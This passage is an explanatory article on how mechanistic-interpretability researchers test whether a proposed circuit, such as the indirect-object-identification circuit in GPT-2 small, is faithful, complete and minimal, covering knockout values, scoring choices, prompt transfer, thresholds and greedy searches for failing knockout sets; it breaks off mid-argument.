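# Testing whether a neural circuit is complete and minimal

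## Circuits, knockouts and what the two tests ask

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and training sets the numbers in that chain without anyone deciding what each part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand how a trained network computes its outputs. They often look for *circuits*, which are subsets of the network's parts that they propose are responsible for some behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

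Completeness requires that a proposed circuit leave out no parts that the network uses, and minimality requires that it include no parts that the network could do without. Both criteria date from a 2022 study of a small language model, and researchers still rely heavily on the study's definitions and example.

### A network as a graph

This sense of "circuit" comes from research on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights connecting them. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of a handful of features and the edges among them. One of the paper's examples is a curve detector built from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

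A coarser graph suits language models. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explained in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* why researchers can take such a model apart. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back in, and layers communicate only through that stream. An attention head picks out ("attends to") certain tokens in the text so far and moves information from their streams into the current token's stream. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own contribution, so a researcher can treat every head as a separate part. The other main kind of part, the MLP layer, transforms each token's stream separately. Because all these components add their results to the residual stream, a head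 in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly, and the graph has an edge from each component to every component downstream of it.

GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 MLP layers and 144 heads, with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe these 156 units as a typical choice of nodes in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use finer nodes in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Their nodes are single neurons in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, and they count the same neuron at two places in a sentence as two nodes.

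### The task and its score

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to find the circuit in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. In a typical sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Each sentence introduces two people and repeats one of their names as the subject of the main clause, and the other name is the answer. They generated the sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

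For the next token, the model produces a logit, a raw score, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues scored the model by the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. At zero the two names are equally likely, and each further unit multiplies the odds for the right name by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "to". Some components raise the logits of both names alike, and Rai and colleagues point out that taking the difference cancels this effect, while using the right name's logit alone would not.

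### Knockouts

A few dozen attention heads can't process a sentence in isolation, because they take their input from the rest of the network. To run a circuit, researchers run the whole model and *knock out* every component outside the circuit, replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task. They treat the model's final logits as the circuit's answer. Many papers call knockout *ablation*.

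Wang and colleagues used as their substitute the component's average output over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and no right answer exists; other substitutes are possible and can change the results. With a knockout in hand, any set of components C has a score:

F(C) = the average logit difference when every component outside C is knocked out.

If M is the whole model, F(M) is the ordinary score, because nothing lies outside M. For any set of components K, F(M∖K) is the score of the model without K, and F(C∖K) is the score of the circuit without K.

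When Wang and colleagues scored the circuit alone, they never knocked out MLP layers, so F(C) is the score of the chosen heads with all the MLP layers still running. In a separate experiment, they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, and the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model favoured the wrong name. Each node in their circuit is a head at a particular token position, so a head that belongs to the circuit only at the last word of the sentence is still knocked out at the other words. The circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes, although its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144.

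### The 26 heads

A simple procedure solves the task. It finds all the names so far, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads that carry out this procedure. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits, in turn, with its contribution on a sentence with three random names, and measured the change in logit difference. Replacing any one of three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop. They then searched in the same way for the heads that influence those three, and for the heads that feed that second group, until they reached the earliest layers.

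The search produced seven classes. In the notation below, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the subject to the word right after its first mention |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the subject's second mention, signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
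| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated subject ("S") |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Act like name movers with the sign reversed, lowering the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, and take over the copying when the name movers are knocked out |

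The evidence behind the labels is uneven. It is good for the name movers. Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They only guess that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. They call three of the early heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are so blurred. But the completeness and minimality tests treat C as a bare list of components, so a circuit could in principle pass both even if every role were misdescribed.

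### Why faithfulness is not enough

The first criterion in the 2022 study is *faithfulness*, which means that the circuit alone should score about as well as the model. The faithfulness gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, measures this. For the 26 heads the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the score. However, a table in the same paper's appendix lists 2.62 for the circuit with nothing removed, which would make the gap about 26%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the percentage also shifts with the details of the knockout and varies widely from one sentence to the next.

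Even a faithfulness gap of zero would not show that a circuit includes every important head. Wang and colleagues also scored a naive circuit of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative name movers and only two induction and two duplicate-token heads. Its gap was about 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than their circuit with twice as many heads, even though it omits two heads with a large direct effect on the output.

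Matching outputs are generally weak evidence about mechanism. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but an exhaustive search for the smallest set of units that carried the answer found two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

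Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with faithfulness using an imaginary model with two identical paths, C₁ and C₂, that share no components. Each path can do the task by itself but fails if any of its components fails. An OR joins the paths, so the model succeeds when at least one of them does. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, then F(M) = 1. F(C₁) is also 1, because C₁ still delivers the answer with C₂ knocked out, and F(C₂) is 1 for the same reason. Each path alone is therefore perfectly faithful, even though the model uses both. Someone who knew only about C₁ would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when C₁ was disabled.

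Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incompleteness largely to redundant paths of this kind, and their analysis suggests that a preference for small circuits makes it worse. They treat every junction in a circuit as an AND (all inputs are necessary), an OR (any one input is enough) or an ADDER (the inputs sum). The smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge into the AND and ADDER junctions but only one edge into each OR. A search that rewards both faithfulness and small size will therefore discard the other edges into each OR.

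### Completeness and minimality defined

The remedy in the 2022 study was to compare circuit and model when damaged as well as when intact. A circuit C is *complete* if the two keep scoring alike whichever of the circuit's components one knocks out of both. Formally, for every subset K of C, the incompleteness score

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. When K is empty this is just the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also a faithful one. In the two-path model, take C₁ as the proposed circuit and let K be all of C₁. Nothing remains of the circuit and it scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the worst possible. The union C₁ ∪ C₂ passes, because any knockout leaves circuit and model with the same working parts.

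The whole model would pass too. If C = M, the two terms are identical for every K and the score is always 0. *Minimality* exists to exclude this answer and milder versions of it. A circuit is minimal if every component v in it makes a difference under at least some conditions: there must be a set K of other components in C for which the minimality score

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. (The running text of Wang and colleagues misprints this formula; the caption to their plot of the results has it right.)

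The set K is needed because circuits can contain redundant paths. Suppose the proposed circuit is C₁ ∪ C₂ and v is one link of C₁. Knocking out v alone changes nothing, since C₂ still does the job. But if C₂ is knocked out first, the circuit scores 1 with v and 0 without it, so v belongs in the circuit. The same argument covers every other link in either path. If the circuit also includes a component w that has no effect on the task, removing w never changes the circuit's score, whatever K is. C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ {w} is therefore faithful and complete but not minimal. A minimal circuit in this sense need not be the smallest faithful one, since C₁ ∪ C₂ is minimal even though C₁ alone is faithful at half the size.

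Completeness must hold for every K, so a single K that fails refutes it. Minimality requires only one suitable K for each component, which makes it easier to show that a component is needed than to show that it isn't, since the latter means ruling out every K. Neither definition gives a threshold for "small" or "large".

Researchers still use these criteria, though not always with the same formulas. Arora and colleagues report near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They measure completeness by knocking out the whole circuit and checking how much of the model's score remains, rather than by the 2022 comparison over every K.

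## What to fix before testing: components, knockout values, score and prompts

The formulas for completeness and minimality both use F. To compute F, a tester has to choose what counts as a component, what to replace its output with, how to score the result and which sentences to test on. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared the knockout procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then re-scored three published circuits under varied procedures: the IOI circuit, a "docstring" circuit that a four-layer model uses to fill in the documentation of a Python function, and a circuit that the open model Pythia 2.8B uses to recall which sport an athlete plays. They measured only faithfulness, but the incompleteness and minimality scores are differences between values of F, so a choice that changes F can change them too.

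### Components

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of heads with particular connections between them, but they tested it by knocking out whole heads. The remaining heads kept all their outgoing connections to each other, including those missing from the circuit diagram. When Miller and colleagues instead knocked out every connection outside the diagram, the circuit's median score rose well above 100% of the model's logit difference, which widens the faithfulness gap just as a score well below 100% would.

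In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a head-level test can miss. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic search that discards an edge if the output barely changes without it. They then tested the edges shared by the circuits for rare, frequent and mixed words. With only those edges running, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. With every outgoing edge of the same components running, it was between 0.51 and 0.99. The difference was 0.22 for the smallest model and 0.85 for the largest. A set of edges that omits much of what the task needs can therefore look almost faithful in a component-level test. Such a test can also miss unnecessary edges, because a head can be indispensable while many of its edges do nothing.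 Splitting a head into smaller parts can therefore change the result of a minimality test.

The score also depends on whether the test restricts heads to specific token positions. The IOI circuit includes each head only at certain positions, and Miller and colleagues found that ignoring this restriction consistently lowered its score. For the docstring circuit, however, enforcing the restriction lowered the score. They took this to mean that the circuit's heads contribute significantly at positions its discoverers had left out. The discoverers had specified positions but ignored them when testing, so their test could not reveal the omission.

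The tests cannot assess components that are never knocked out. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that GPT-2 small still did the task well with any single MLP layer removed, except the first, so they left the MLPs intact, even though knocking out all the later MLPs together breaks the task. Because the MLPs run in every term of both formulas, no choice of K can show that the circuit lacks an MLP it needs or that an MLP is unnecessary.

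Alexandre Variengien, one of Wang's co-authors, later tried a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference. He reported the results in a comment on the team's companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*. The model kept 50% of its logit difference when the MLPs could act anywhere along the circuit's paths, and 22% when he preserved only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. Both figures varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many more paths matter.

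### Knockout value

Four substitutes for a component's output are common.

| Value | What replaces the output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A row of zeros | Deletes everything, including constants that later components rely on |
| Noise | The output when random noise disturbs the input | Can push the model far outside its normal range of activity |
| Mean | The average output over a reference set of sentences | Keeps whatever those sentences have in common |
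| Resampled | The output on one other sentence | Brings in that sentence's own answer |

Wang and colleagues first replaced heads' outputs with zeros and got noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a fixed offset. Using means or resampled values avoids this problem because it removes only the information that varies between sentences, but it also leaves the constant information in place.

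Miller and colleagues showed that the knockout value can change which circuit is correct. They used a model made with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a tiny transformer, so they could read off the correct circuit. At each position in a string, the model computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every string, so a resampled value carries the same information as the original, and a minimal circuit leaves the edge out. Replacing the value with zeros destroys that information, so the circuit needs the edge to do the task. An earlier study had graded three search algorithms against the circuit that zeros require, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling, and all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues graded them against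 the resampling circuit instead, with all three searching over edges, each recovered it perfectly.

The same issue nearly misled the IOI team. In an early version of the study, described in the companion post, the team replaced each head's output with its average over IOI sentences from the same template. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average output of a duplicate-token head still indicated that some name had occurred twice, even if it no longer identified the name. Knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect, and these heads looked unnecessary. A minimality test using these averages would have rejected them. A circuit without them could also have looked complete, because the averages would still have supplied the information that a name was repeated.

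The published study took its averages from sentences with three different names, so the averages carry no information about a repeated name. The team averaged within each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Averaging across templates would blur grammatical information unrelated to choosing between the names.

Even with the reference set settled, the score depends on how many sentences go into the average. Wang and colleagues used around seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness kept rising as they added more. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and the sports circuit shows one possible reason. With all of Pythia 2.8B knocked out by averages, the model named the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing among three sports. With resampled values it scored 0%, because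 the substitute sentence always concerned an athlete from a different sport. The circuit alone also scored 0% with resampled values. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

They conclude that the knockout value is part of the definition of the task. For example, zeros are suitable if the tester wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while means are suitable if the tester takes that for granted and asks only how the model picks the right name. A tester who changes the value midway is testing the circuit against a different task.

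### Score

F is an average over sentences, and averages can hide errors that cancel. Suppose there are only two prompts, with these logit differences:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Circuit | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The faithfulness gap is |3 − 3| = 0, yet the circuit is wrong by 1 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute differences on each prompt gives 1. Lawrence Chan, who helped answer the IOI paper's reviewers, made this point in a review posted under the companion post. He says the IOI circuit does poorly when the mean absolute difference replaces the difference in means, although he still thinks the difference in means is the right measure for the task as the paper defines it.

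Switching to the per-prompt version can raise the incompleteness and minimality scores but never lower them, because an average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference of the averages. The switch can therefore make the completeness test harder to pass and the minimality test easier. For example, a component that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has a minimality score of 0 under the original formula and 2 under the per-prompt one.

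A percentage score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. In the example, the circuit recovers 80% of the model's score on the first prompt and 200% on the second. The average of these percentages is 140%, but the ratio of the circuit's average score to the model's average score is 100%. Wang and colleagues reported the ratio of averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got substantially higher figures for the IOI circuit, which recovered tens of thousands of percent on some prompts.

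Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are mostly harmless. They occur where the model itself barely prefers the right answer, so the percentage is calculated by dividing by a number close to zero. In logits, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on prompts where the model's preference was strong. This is a good reason to compare circuit and model in logits, but cancellation is still a problem there.

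Accuracy is a much less sensitive measure. The circuit in the example picks the right name both times, as the model does, and would still do so if its logit differences fell to 0.1. A circuit also gains accuracy by being right where the model is wrong. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of about 9 million IOI sentences and had particular trouble with some names, such as Lisa. A circuit that answered all of these correctly would score higher than the model, even though it would be a worse description of the model.

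A fourth option, KL divergence, compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with the circuit's. It is never negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel, and it detects a change that raises both names' logits equally, which the logit difference misses. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied it to the inputs on which the circuit and model differ most, instead of taking an average. But KL divergence also registers changes unrelated to the two names. A head that only affects how likely "the" is after "gave a drink to" could count as necessary under KL divergence even though it doesn't affect the logit difference. Wu and colleagues ran into numerical problems with KL divergence and used a difference in probabilities instead.

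### Prompts

Researchers usually find a circuit on one set of sentences and name it after the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such circuits still work when the wording changes. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule that determines the answer. For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on each one and scored it on the other, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

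Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In one task, the model read a list of objects and the boxes that held them, then had to say what was in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means it matches the model. Because a complete circuit must be faithful, that circuit is incomplete for the task as most people would describe it. One-way transfer can also matter for minimality. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers failed on sums of three, so the larger, three-number circuit may contain parts that do nothing on sums of two.

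Mixing prompts doesn't solve the problem. The same study combined arithmetic with the box questions in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The separate circuits did no better on their own tasks (0.92 and 0.60), and neither worked on the other's task. The combined circuit shared 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the arithmetic one and 55% with only the box one, while 2% were in neither. Its high faithfulness therefore didn't reveal that it combined two mechanisms. Mixing also distorts minimality scores, because an edge that matters on only half the prompts shows half its effect in the average and can fall below a cutoff that it would clear on its own prompts.

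Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task because the task can be worded in endless ways. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups.

However, low overlap is weak evidence of different mechanisms, as the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues shows. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of the five models, which produced 75 circuits. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, which could suggest specialisation. But adding the edges specific to one band to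 the common core improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the band the edges came from.

Repeated searches within one band produced circuits that differed almost as much. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches, yet a circuit from one search worked about equally well on the data for another. This is probably because several paths can carry the same signal, and small chance differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps. Each band's own edges still had a slight accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029, which nearly disappeared when zeros replaced the resampled values. The evidence comes from one artificial task in one family of models, so it doesn't show that every structural difference is functionally unimportant.

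The transfer results from Rai, Geva and Yao are better evidence of real differences between circuits than overlap is, because transfer tests what each circuit can do. Overlap would have been a poor predictor of those results. Median edge overlap (where 1 means identical edges) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had already argued for comparing circuits by faithfulness. In that paper, a fast search method produced circuits that overlapped well with earlier ones but were less faithful than those from a refined version of the method.

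### The threshold for "small"

The definitions don't specify thresholds, and a tester who sets them after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. Thresholds also affect which components are included in a circuit. Wang and colleagues included eight backup name movers because each changed the logit difference by more than 2% after the name movers were knocked out, a selection they call arbitrary. A higher cutoff would have given a smaller circuit that was more likely to be incomplete, and a lower one would have added heads that might then fail minimality.

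Sampling noise limits how low a threshold can sensibly be set. Variengien puts the standard deviation of GPT-2 small's logit difference at around 30% of its mean. An average over 100 sentences then has a standard error of about 3%, and reducing that to 1% takes about 900 sentences. Scoring the circuit and the model on the same sentences removes some of this noise, but an effect of 1% measured on a few dozen sentences still means little. The search for the circuit adds further noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as a product of both the model and the procedure used to estimate it, and notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 sentences from the same pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. A better way of scoring edges made the four circuits agree more closely in many cases,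 so part of the disagreement came from the scoring method.

Two of the 2026 studies show how to fix a threshold beforehand. Rai, Geva and Yao repeatedly resampled each variant's test sentences to estimate how much a circuit's score would vary by chance. They counted a transfer as failed only if the score dropped by more than the larger of the two variants' estimates. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 cutoffs for their search using only the mixed control words, chose one for each model, and applied it unchanged to every frequency band. A neighbouring cutoff could double or triple the size of a circuit, but it changed their transfer figures by at most 5.9 percentage points.

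A percentage threshold also requires stating which score counts as 0%. Wang and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the model's. Rai, Geva and Yao first subtract the score of the fully knocked-out model from both. That score can be negative when knockouts use resampling. If the model scores 4, the circuit 2 and the fully knocked-out model −4, the first method gives 50% and the second 75%, so the circuit would meet a 70% target only under the second method.

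The threshold should also include an upper limit. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m, where 1 would be a perfect match. A rule requiring only "at least 80%" would accept that circuit. Lowering the cutoff for including features made the circuit larger and moved the score towards 1, but slowly and with reversals, so a circuit that passes at one size can fail at a slightly larger one.

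## Testing completeness by searching for knockouts where circuit and model diverge

A circuit is complete only if the incompleteness score stays small for every subset K of its components, so testers look for a subset that makes it large. Once they have settled on components, knockout value, score and prompts, the test goes like this:

1. Choose a set K of components inside the circuit C.
2. Knock out K and everything outside C, and record the circuit's score, F(C∖K).
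3. Restore everything outside C, keep K knocked out, and record the model's score, F(M∖K).
4. Take the absolute difference, which is the incompleteness score for this K.
5. Repeat with other sets and keep the largest score.

The result depends heavily on which sets the tester knocks out. We can see why by adding a third path to the earlier two-path model. Three identical paths, C₁, C₂ and C₃, now feed an OR. Each path is a chain of three links and fails if any link fails. A researcher has found the first two paths and proposes the circuit C = C₁ ∪ C₂.

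| K | F(C∖K) | F(M∖K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One link of C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All of C₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One link of C₁ and one of C₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit and the model both succeed as long as one of the two known paths works. The omission shows up only when K breaks both paths, because the model can then still use C₃ while the circuit has no working path. Of the 64 subsets of C, 49 break both paths, but a tester who knocked out only one link or one whole path at a time would never find any of them. The omission is much easier to find in the original example, where the proposed circuit is C₁ alone and the model has only one other path, because every K except the empty set gives a score of 1.

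Testing every subset would settle whether the circuit is complete. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each needs two scores averaged over many sentences. At one second per score, this would take more than four years, and each extra component would double the time. The 200-neuron circuits mentioned earlier have about 10⁶⁰ subsets. The naive IOI circuit has only 13 heads, so testing all 8,192 subsets would take under five hours at the same speed.

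### Three ways of choosing K

Wang and colleagues chose subsets K of their 26-head circuit in three ways. First, they drew ten subsets uniformly at random, so each head had a 50% chance of being included. Second, they let K be a whole class of heads, such as all the name movers. With the name movers removed from both, the circuit should do badly, but the model might still do well if it has substitutes that the circuit lacks. Third, they built subsets with a greedy search, which at each step adds the head that appears to most widen the gap between circuit and model.

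They also plotted the result for the empty set, K = ∅, where the incompleteness score equals the faithfulness gap. Niels and Iván, who examined the three criteria during a 2023–24 AI safety training programme, object to this overlap because it often means completeness adds nothing to faithfulness. They would prefer criteria that measure separate things.

One could instead compare how much the circuit's and model's scores drop when K is knocked out. But Niels and Iván note that this relative version of completeness would pass circuits that are clearly incomplete. In one of their toy models, node A does half of a task and node B₁ does the other half, with B₂ ready to take over from B₁. The circuit {A} scores 0.5 and the model scores 1. Knocking out A lowers both scores by 0.5, so the drops match even though the circuit lacks half the task. It seems better to leave K = ∅ in the definition and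 report its score separately, so that readers can see how much worse the other sets are.

### The greedy search

The appendix to the IOI paper prints the greedy algorithm, which runs as follows:

1. Start with K empty.
2. Draw k heads at random from those in the circuit that are not yet in K.
3. For each drawn head v, compute |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.
4. Add to K the head with the largest value.
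5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then return K.

Wang and colleagues set k to 10 for the full circuit and 5 for the naive one, so that each round considered a similar share of the heads. Without the random draw, every run would produce the same set. They ran the procedure ten times and kept the five sets with the highest incompleteness scores, counting partly built sets as candidates. A run of seven rounds takes about 70 evaluations in step 3, so ten runs take about 700, a tiny fraction of what an exhaustive search would need.

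The formula in step 3 doesn't match the paper's main text. According to the main text, the search chose heads to maximise the incompleteness score. That would require a comparison with the model:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(M∖(K ∪ {v}))|

The printed formula contains no M. It measures how much the circuit's own score changes when v is removed, which is the *minimality* score of v. A search that followed it literally would never run the model while building K, and would measure incompleteness only at the end, when the team ranked the finished and partly built sets.

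The two rules can choose different heads. Suppose circuit and model both score 3 when intact, and the random draw contains heads a and b:

| Head removed | Circuit | Model | Change in circuit's score | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The printed rule adds *a* to the knockout set, whereas the rule in the main text adds *b*. Removing *a* affects the circuit and the model equally, so it provides no evidence about completeness. The printed rule also assigns no value to a head that acts only through components outside the circuit, because removing that head changes the model's score but not the circuit's.

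This doesn't undermine the high incompleteness scores that the search found, because a score is valid for its K however that K was found. But if the team ran the printed rule, the search optimized the wrong quantity and could more easily have missed worse sets. The discrepancy would matter more for a circuit that passed. Readers can check the team's released code to see which rule produced the numbers, and anyone who reimplements the search should use the version with M.

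Redundancy can hinder a greedy search even with the right rule. In the three-path model, no single link has any effect at first, so the first choice is arbitrary. The second round finds the problem if the draw includes a link from the other path. If the circuit contained five redundant paths, the search would have to break four of them before removing another link made a difference, and it could waste choices on paths already broken.

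### Results for the IOI circuit

The random sets and the class knockouts all gave small scores, and Wang and colleagues write that these two methods suggested the circuit was complete. Then the greedy search found sets with scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's intact score of 3.56. (The circuit's faithfulness also happens to be 87%, but the two figures are unrelated.) The paper lists four of the greedy sets, without a separate score for each:

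| Heads in K | Classes they come from |
|---|---|
| 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5, 2.2 | Name movers, induction, previous-token |
| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | Name mover, negative name movers, S-inhibition, induction, previous-token |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | Negative name mover, induction, previous-token |
| 9.9, 11.10, 10.7, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | Name mover, negative name movers, backup name mover, duplicate-token, induction, previous-token |

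Every set mixes at least three classes, which explains why knocking out one class at a time missed them. The random draws probably missed them because of their size. Including each of the 26 heads with probability 1/2 gives a K of about 13 heads, and fewer than 1.5% of all subsets have seven heads or fewer, as these four do. Removing half the circuit will often remove heads that the model also needs. For example, the circuit's score falls to 0.24 when only the four S-inhibition heads are missing. If the circuit and the model both fail, their scores agree whether or not the circuit is complete. Drawing the size of K first and then a random set of that size would test small sets more often.

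It is also unclear how small the "small" scores were. The model scores roughly 3.4 without its name movers, a loss of only about 5%. A table elsewhere in the appendix gives 2.11 for the circuit without its name movers. The difference, about 1.3, is more than a third of the model's intact score. But this table also gives the lower figure of 2.62 for the intact circuit, so it may come from a different run, and the difference in the main experiment may have been smaller. Still, applying a strict threshold would require the individual scores.

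Wang and colleagues concede that the mixture of head classes makes it hard to tell how the circuit is incomplete. All four sets in the table include at least one induction head and one previous-token head, which work together to signal that a name has occurred before. The model may have other ways of detecting this repetition that the circuit lacks. But four sets is a small sample, and a search that followed the rule as printed would tend to collect influential heads whether or not they were related to what the circuit omits.

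The naive circuit is more faithful than the 26-head circuit, but the model scored much higher than the naive circuit when both were given the same random-set or class knockouts, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The 26-head circuit had no such gap under either method, so by this evidence it is an improvement. Under the greedy search, however, the gaps were similarly large for both circuits.

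One possible reason is that the worst-case score has little room to rise. If a knockout reduces the circuit's performance to zero and leaves the model untouched, the incompleteness score is 3.56, and 3.09 is already close to that. (Scores above 3.56 are possible, since a damaged circuit can favour the wrong name.) Because both circuits score near this level, we can't use the worst case to rank them, but we can use the random and class results, even though they come from weaker attacks. Comparisons of circuits should therefore report the typical score as well as the worst one.

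### What to do with a K that fails

A single set K whose score exceeds the tester's chosen threshold refutes completeness. It also identifies an experiment for which predictions based on the circuit would be wrong. Someone who used the IOI circuit to predict the performance remaining after knocking out one of the four sets above would be off by up to 3.09 logits.

The search doesn't identify the missing component, because K contains only heads that are already in the circuit. Niels and Iván complain that the score gives no indication of how to improve the circuit. That is true, but K is a good starting point. A tester can first shrink it by restoring its heads one at a time and dropping from K any that the divergence doesn't depend on. With the remaining heads knocked out, the model must be relying on something outside the circuit, which the tester can look for with ordinary search methods.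 Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers this way, after seeing the behaviour survive the loss of the three name movers.

The sign of the difference is also informative, although the absolute value in the formula discards it. If the damaged model scores higher than the damaged circuit, components outside the circuit are helping with the task. If the model scores lower, those components are, on balance, hurting performance.

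Niels and Iván also show that a high incompleteness score doesn't always mean the circuit needs more components. In another of their toy models, node A does the whole task alone. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, which cancel when the model sums the nodes' outputs. Knocking out a node sets its output to zero. The circuit {A, −1} fails the task because nothing cancels the −1, so the circuit is unfaithful and therefore incomplete. Adding the +1 node would fix this, but so would removing the −1 node, since {A} is faithful and complete.

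The oddity depends partly on the knockout value. If the tester knocked out nodes by replacing their outputs with their averages, the +1 node would still supply +1, and {A, −1} would work. Niels and Iván reply that the problem returns in a realistic version where the pair isn't perfectly constant. A tester with a high score should try removing suspicious components from the circuit as well as adding new ones.

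Their most basic objection is that the test only ever removes components, whereas one might expect a completeness test to check whether *adding* a component would improve the circuit. In fact the formula does involve an addition. The model without K consists of the circuit without K plus everything outside the circuit:

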